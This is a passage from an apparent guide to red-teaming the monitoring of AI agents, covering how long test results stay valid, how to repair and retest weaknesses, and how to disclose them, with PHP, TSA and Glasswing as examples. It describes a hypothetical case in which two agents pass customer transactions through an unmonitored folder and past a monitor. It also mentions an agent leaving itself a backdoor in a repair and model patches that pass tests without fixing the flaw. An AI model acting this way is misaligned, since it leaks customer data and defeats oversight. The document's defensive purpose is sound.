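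Automated tests are easier to repeat than tests run by people. Kaur writes that repeating a trial properly means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. A machine can do this overnight, but a person remembers what worked last time. Majumdar and colleagues describe an approach in computer security that replaces periodic manual tests of defences with continuous automated assessment.

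A sensible approach is for a company to have people look for new kinds of attack and pass each one to an automated attacker, which can try hundreds of variations and measure how often they work. The company can then rerun the automated part with little effort, and bring people back when the system has changed enough to make new kinds of attack likely.

### How quickly a result expires

A clean result applies to the agent, monitor and permissions that the team tested. A weakness the team found lasts longer, until something removes it. The table compares the two.

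| What changes | A clean result | A weakness the team found |
|---|---|---|
| The company adopts a more capable agent | Expires at once | Probably remains, and may be easier to use |
| The company changes the monitor or its instructions | Expires at once | May remain or disappear |
| The agent gains a permission | Expires for anything the new permission allows | Remains |
| The agent loses a permission | Mostly still holds | Disappears if the attack needed that permission |
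| Details of the monitor leak | Expires if the testers didn't have those details | Remains, and more attackers may find it |

These changes can come before a test is finished. Suppose the company changes its agent every two months on average, its monitor every three months and the agent's permissions every month. If the changes come independently and at random, the average time until the next one is 1/(1/2 + 1/3 + 1) months, or about 17 days, so a three-week test would usually be out of date before it ended. The company should freeze the system during the test, or at least log each change so that the testers know which version they attacked.

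Publication adds more delay. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November, but by 22 September it had published a summary of its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The reviews were still useful for judging Anthropic's reasoning, but a reader interested in the newest model needed other evidence. METR put the assessment period, February to March 2026, in the title of its *Frontier Risk Report*, which makes the findings hard to mistake for current ones.

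A fixed expiry date is a poor substitute for a list of changes, since a system can change completely in a week or hardly at all in six months. It is still worth having as a backstop, because companies don't notice every change.

### A model paragraph

Careful wording takes little extra space. When AISI used a monitor to count how often models tried to cheat in its tests, it acknowledged that the monitor may have missed some attempts and described the counts as lower bounds. The payments company could report a clean test of its redesigned agent like this:

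From 2 to 20 November 2026, two outside testers played a hostile agent with the payment agent's permissions and tried to send transaction data out of the company without triggering an alarm. They knew that a monitor existed but had not read its instructions. They made 60 attempts based on 12 ideas, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar attempts is 4.9%. If each idea counts as a single attempt, the bound is 22%. In a separate exercise, the same testers found three of four weaknesses that we had planted. They did not test flawed code, groups of agents or attacks lasting more than a day. The result applies to the agent, monitor and permissions in use on 2 November. It will expire when we replace the agent, change the monitor or add a permission, and on 20 May 2027 at the latest.

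If some attempts had succeeded, the paragraph would give their number, the highest miss rate any one method reached, and how many kinds of attack appeared only once. None of this would require describing an attack. The company might want to shorten the paragraph to "outside experts failed to defeat our monitoring", which is true of those 60 attempts but would lead most readers to believe far more than the test established.

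## Repairing the defence, testing it again and disclosing the weakness

The payments company's clean test in November did not cover agents working together. Suppose two testers return in January to test this, and by the third day they have published customer transactions on a public web page. The payment agent writes a test report after each fix, and the company copies the reports to a shared folder. Another agent, which maintains the public help pages, can read that folder. Playing both agents, the testers pass the 50 transactions through the folder and publish them as sample data. This works in eight of ten attempts. No monitor reads the test reports, and the one that reads the help pages classifies the transactions as invented examples.

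### Ranking the finding

The testers also found a way for an agent to run up a large computing bill. That could cost more in a week than a leak of 50 anonymous transactions, but the company would see the bill and could stop the agent. The company should prioritise the leak because it is irreversible and every payment agent already has the permissions needed to cause one.

The company can stop the leak that afternoon by cutting off the help-page agent's access to the folder, then work out a proper repair. Similarly, if one of the US nuclear regulator's mock attacks exposes a significant weakness at a power plant, the plant has to put a stopgap in place before the inspectors leave.

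A severity score alone is a poor guide to urgency. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. In October 2026 its maintainers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let outsiders run their own code on a server. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, they left a third flaw for a routine release because it needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. That flaw was rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity and was public for almost four weeks before the fix came out on 19 November. But Bar (2026), in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, knew of no attacks using it, so the decision to wait seems to have been sound.

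The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer saw the first signs of one of the October flaws in 2024. Nobody could show a working attack at the time, so problems with a clear impact took priority. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day.

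Operators of AI agents face the same risk with every new model, so each time they should re-rank any weakness they had ranked low only because exploiting it took more skill than their agents had.

### Patching the case or replacing the assumption

The quickest repair for the leak, which might take a day, is to have a monitor read the test reports. But this would not correct the company's mistaken assumption that everything leaving the agent's environment passed through the monitored gateway. Suppose an engineer checks and finds 11 other kinds of file that bypass it, such as error logs and saved settings. If each independently has a 20% chance of being usable for a theft, the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.8^11, or about 91%. The patch would stop the testers' attack but leave the company almost as exposed as before.

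The company could replace the assumption by deleting every file at the end of a task unless it is on a short list, and sending the listed files through the gateway. That might take three weeks and break a few tools that relied on the old files. It is worth the trouble here because the assumption fails in so many places, but the patch would have been enough if the engineer had found no other routes.

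PHP's maintainers had to replace much more code. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) explains that the fix for one flaw changed 390 files. The old code could abandon a task partway through when memory ran out, and no one could guarantee that this was safe everywhere. The new code finishes what it is doing first.

Large repairs are easy to put off. PHP's security team had several possible fixes after 2024, but each risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The team decided by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions. A company can avoid a similar delay by naming one person to choose the repair by a fixed date. It should also keep the finding open after the quick patch,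 which will have removed the pressure to make the larger repair.

Who writes the repair also matters, because a hostile payment agent could leave itself a way through. Using a different AI model removes that conflict of interest, but that model may still do the job badly. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious software flaws under varying conditions. Few of the repairs were complete. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but whoever writes a repair, passing the test it was written to pass is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed.

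### Retesting with someone else

Even skilled people miss parts of a problem they have worked on for weeks. PHP's November release came 29 days after the emergency release and fixed 17 more flaws, seven of them critical. Bar lists one of those seven as an incomplete fix for an October flaw.

A repair, like new code, should be tested by someone other than its author. The payments company should bring in a third tester, who worked on neither the repair nor the original attack. The first two testers can help by withholding some of what they found, for example by showing the engineers only six of 12 variations of the leak that worked. If the repair stops all six of those but only two of the other six, the engineers have mostly repaired the examples they were shown.

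The retest needs more attempts if the original attack was less reliable. The leak worked in eight of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 80% and the repair did nothing, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, so ten failed attempts would show that the repair had helped. An attack that worked only 10% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time without any repair. To bring the 95% upper bound on the leak's success rate after the repair below 10%, the tester needs 29 independent attempts without a success.

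Suppose the third tester gets data out on the fourth attempt, using a file type that an engineer had added to the approved list to keep an old tool working. The company removes that file type from the list and restarts the count from zero, because the first three failures were against a different system. This time all 29 attempts fail. The company also has to run a normal week's work through the new gateway. If it blocks 40 honest reports a day, engineers will soon ask for exemptions, and one of those may bring the weakness back.

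A company that changes a defence without retesting it cannot show that the change worked. This is true of the patches OpenAI made after METR's exercise, because METR has not checked them.

#### Keeping the case as a permanent test

Once the repair holds, the company can turn the attack into an automatic test and run it after every change to the agent, the monitor or the permissions. This protects against someone accidentally undoing the repair later, when nobody remembers why it was made.

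An AI monitor can give different verdicts on the same case, so running each case only once would cause frequent false alarms. With 40 saved cases, each of which the monitor catches 95% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one in a round is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. The company could instead run each case 20 times and investigate any that the monitor catches fewer than 16 times. If nothing has changed, about one round in ten will then raise a false alarm. If the catch rate for one case has fallen to 60%, the test has about a 95% chance of revealing it.

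Saved cases lose value as people tune the monitor to pass them. The company can slow this by generating new variations for each round and by keeping the cases away from the staff who write the monitor's instructions. It must also keep the cases out of any folder its agents can search.

### What covert tests at American airports led to

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, has undercover staff try to get guns and simulated bombs past its own checkpoints. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the TSA had no systematic process for ensuring that anyone considered the recommendations from these tests. In 2015, the TSA set up a process for dealing with system-wide weaknesses. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that by September 2018 covert testers had submitted nine weaknesses to this process and the TSA had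 formally resolved none. In some cases, the TSA had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

The TSA was much quicker to change its training. HSToday reports that between May 2015 and June 2019 the agency used covert tests and reports of emerging threats to identify 62 potential risks that might call for new training, and made changes for 56 of them. Rewriting a course is probably easier than getting several offices to agree on new equipment or procedures. But if screeners were missing things because of their equipment, changing the training can leave the underlying weakness in place.

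GAO made nine recommendations, and the TSA carried out all of them. Since June 2019, the TSA's rules have required it to name an owner for each weakness and draw up a plan within 60 days. It reviews every case each quarter, and cases that miss their deadlines go to the agency's leadership. Sixty days would be too long for a company that changes its agent every two months, because the agent could change before the weakness had an owner. The payments company could reasonably allow two days.

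The public can see that the process for making repairs improved, but not whether screeners now catch more weapons. GAO examined about 15,600 tests from an 18-month period, some run by airport staff and some by headquarters staff. The TSA later concluded that neither group's results were reliable enough for a national analysis. In March 2020 it started again with specially trained teams, standard test items and a nationally representative sample of airports. That should allow a fair comparison over time, but the government classifies the detection rates.

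The payments company can avoid the first of these problems by measuring the same thing before and after a repair. Changing the testers, the attacks and the scoring between rounds may improve each, but it makes the two results impossible to compare. If the company wants better attacks in the second round, it should also run the old ones.

### Finding weaknesses faster than people can fix them

AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still do much of the work of confirming and repairing them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which outside partners use its models to find flaws in important software and Anthropic reports some of its own findings to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a count by the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's figures of 2 November.

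| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers and not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to them | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the 5,276 flaws were marked as fixed, and the gap between findings and fixes was growing. VulnCheck calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

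These figures make the project look less useful than it probably is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, so flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products don't appear. Many of the 37,966 candidates may also turn out not to be flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

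Checking is a bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, which leaves the checking to them. Between July and the October release, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

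A company that tests its monitoring with automated attackers could end up in the same position. If the attackers find ten weaknesses a month and its engineers can repair four, 36 will be waiting after six months. Hiring more engineers helps, but sorting the weaknesses by the assumption that failed may help more. If 30 of the 36 come from three false assumptions, three large repairs will fix most of them. PHP's team uses AI to group reports with the same root cause, though a person makes every decision.

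The company should also be willing to move people from finding weaknesses to fixing them. A known weakness that is written down but not yet fixed is arguably worse than an undiscovered one if an agent can get access to the list. Some testing still has to continue, because the next weakness found might be more serious than any already waiting to be fixed.

### What to disclose, and when

Publishing a weakness lets other companies look for it in their own systems and lets the public judge how good the defence was. It can also show attackers what to try. The main choices are to publish everything immediately, wait until the repair is ready, or publish only a summary.

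| Disclosure | What others gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full, at once | They can protect themselves immediately and check the finding | Attackers can use the details before anyone has a repair |
| Full, after a delay | They get the details together with a repair | Word leaks early, or the company keeps extending the delay |
| Summary only | They learn which assumption failed and how serious it was | They can't check the finding or reproduce it |

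PHP's maintainers planned to delay publication until Thursday 22 October 2026, ten weeks after the first report of a working attack. On the Tuesday of that week, an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on a technology forum, screenshots spread, and a security firm publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day. The forum user later said they hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

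They could do that because they had finished the main fix on 18 October. If the leak had come in mid-September, before anyone had formally proposed that fix, website owners would have known about the danger for weeks with no fix to install. A long delay also gives more people time to talk. If 20 people know a secret and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10%, and with 100 people it is about 39%.

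Attackers seem to have reacted within hours. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes decoy servers that received the first request resembling the attack about seven hours after the leak and about 16 hours before the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also describes reports of attempts on 17 October. One software supplier cited reports of attacks to justify shipping its own fixes early, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. If attackers did know beforehand, the delay protected less than the maintainers thought.

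The leak also led to bad advice. Daubois writes that the most commonly recommended stopgap setting helped with only one of the two flaws. A company that plans a delay should therefore have a short, accurate notice with a tested stopgap ready from the first day.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. It is hard to tell whether the companies and governments overreacted, because the alarm may have led so many people to install the fix in time.

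#### How AI monitoring differs

Millions of servers run PHP, so their owners had to learn about the flaws to protect themselves. A monitor that a company built for its own agents usually protects only that company. Outsiders don't need the exact steps of the attack, but they may well have made the same false assumption in their own monitors, and a summary is enough for them to check for it. If the company sells the monitor or builds it into a product, its customers need more detail, so it makes more sense to give them the full details after a delay.

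GAO issued a classified report on the airport tests in January 2019 and a public version in April that left out the detection rates and descriptions of the weaknesses. The public version still revealed that the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses, and members of Congress questioned the delay at a hearing that year. But without the rates, nobody outside government could use it to judge the screening, so an AI company that publishes a summary of its red-team tests should include the success rates.

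A published description of a weakness may also reach the training data of models that the monitor will later watch. A company that waits to publish until it has completely repaired the weakness removes most of the danger to itself. Waiting does less for other companies with the same weakness, because a model can learn from the page long after publication. It is uncertain how much a model would gain from one page among billions, but a company loses little by sending the steps of an attack directly to the people who need them instead of putting them on the public web. Developers can also filter such pages out of their training data, though they can't count on every other developer doing so.

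Internal documents are a more immediate problem, since agents that write code often read the company's bug reports. The company should give agents a version of the report on the January leak that contains only the changes to make, and keep the testers' logs where no agent can access them.

For the January leak, the company could publish a summary once the retest is over. In it, the company would explain that two agents could pass data through a folder that no monitor read, because it had wrongly assumed that everything left through the gateway. It would also report that the attack worked in eight of ten attempts before the repair and in none of 29 afterwards, and that the first version of the repair failed its retest. The company could send the full logs privately to other firms that use the same agent software. So that the company cannot delay publication indefinitely, the contract should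 let the testers publish the summary themselves after, say, 90 days, without a company veto.
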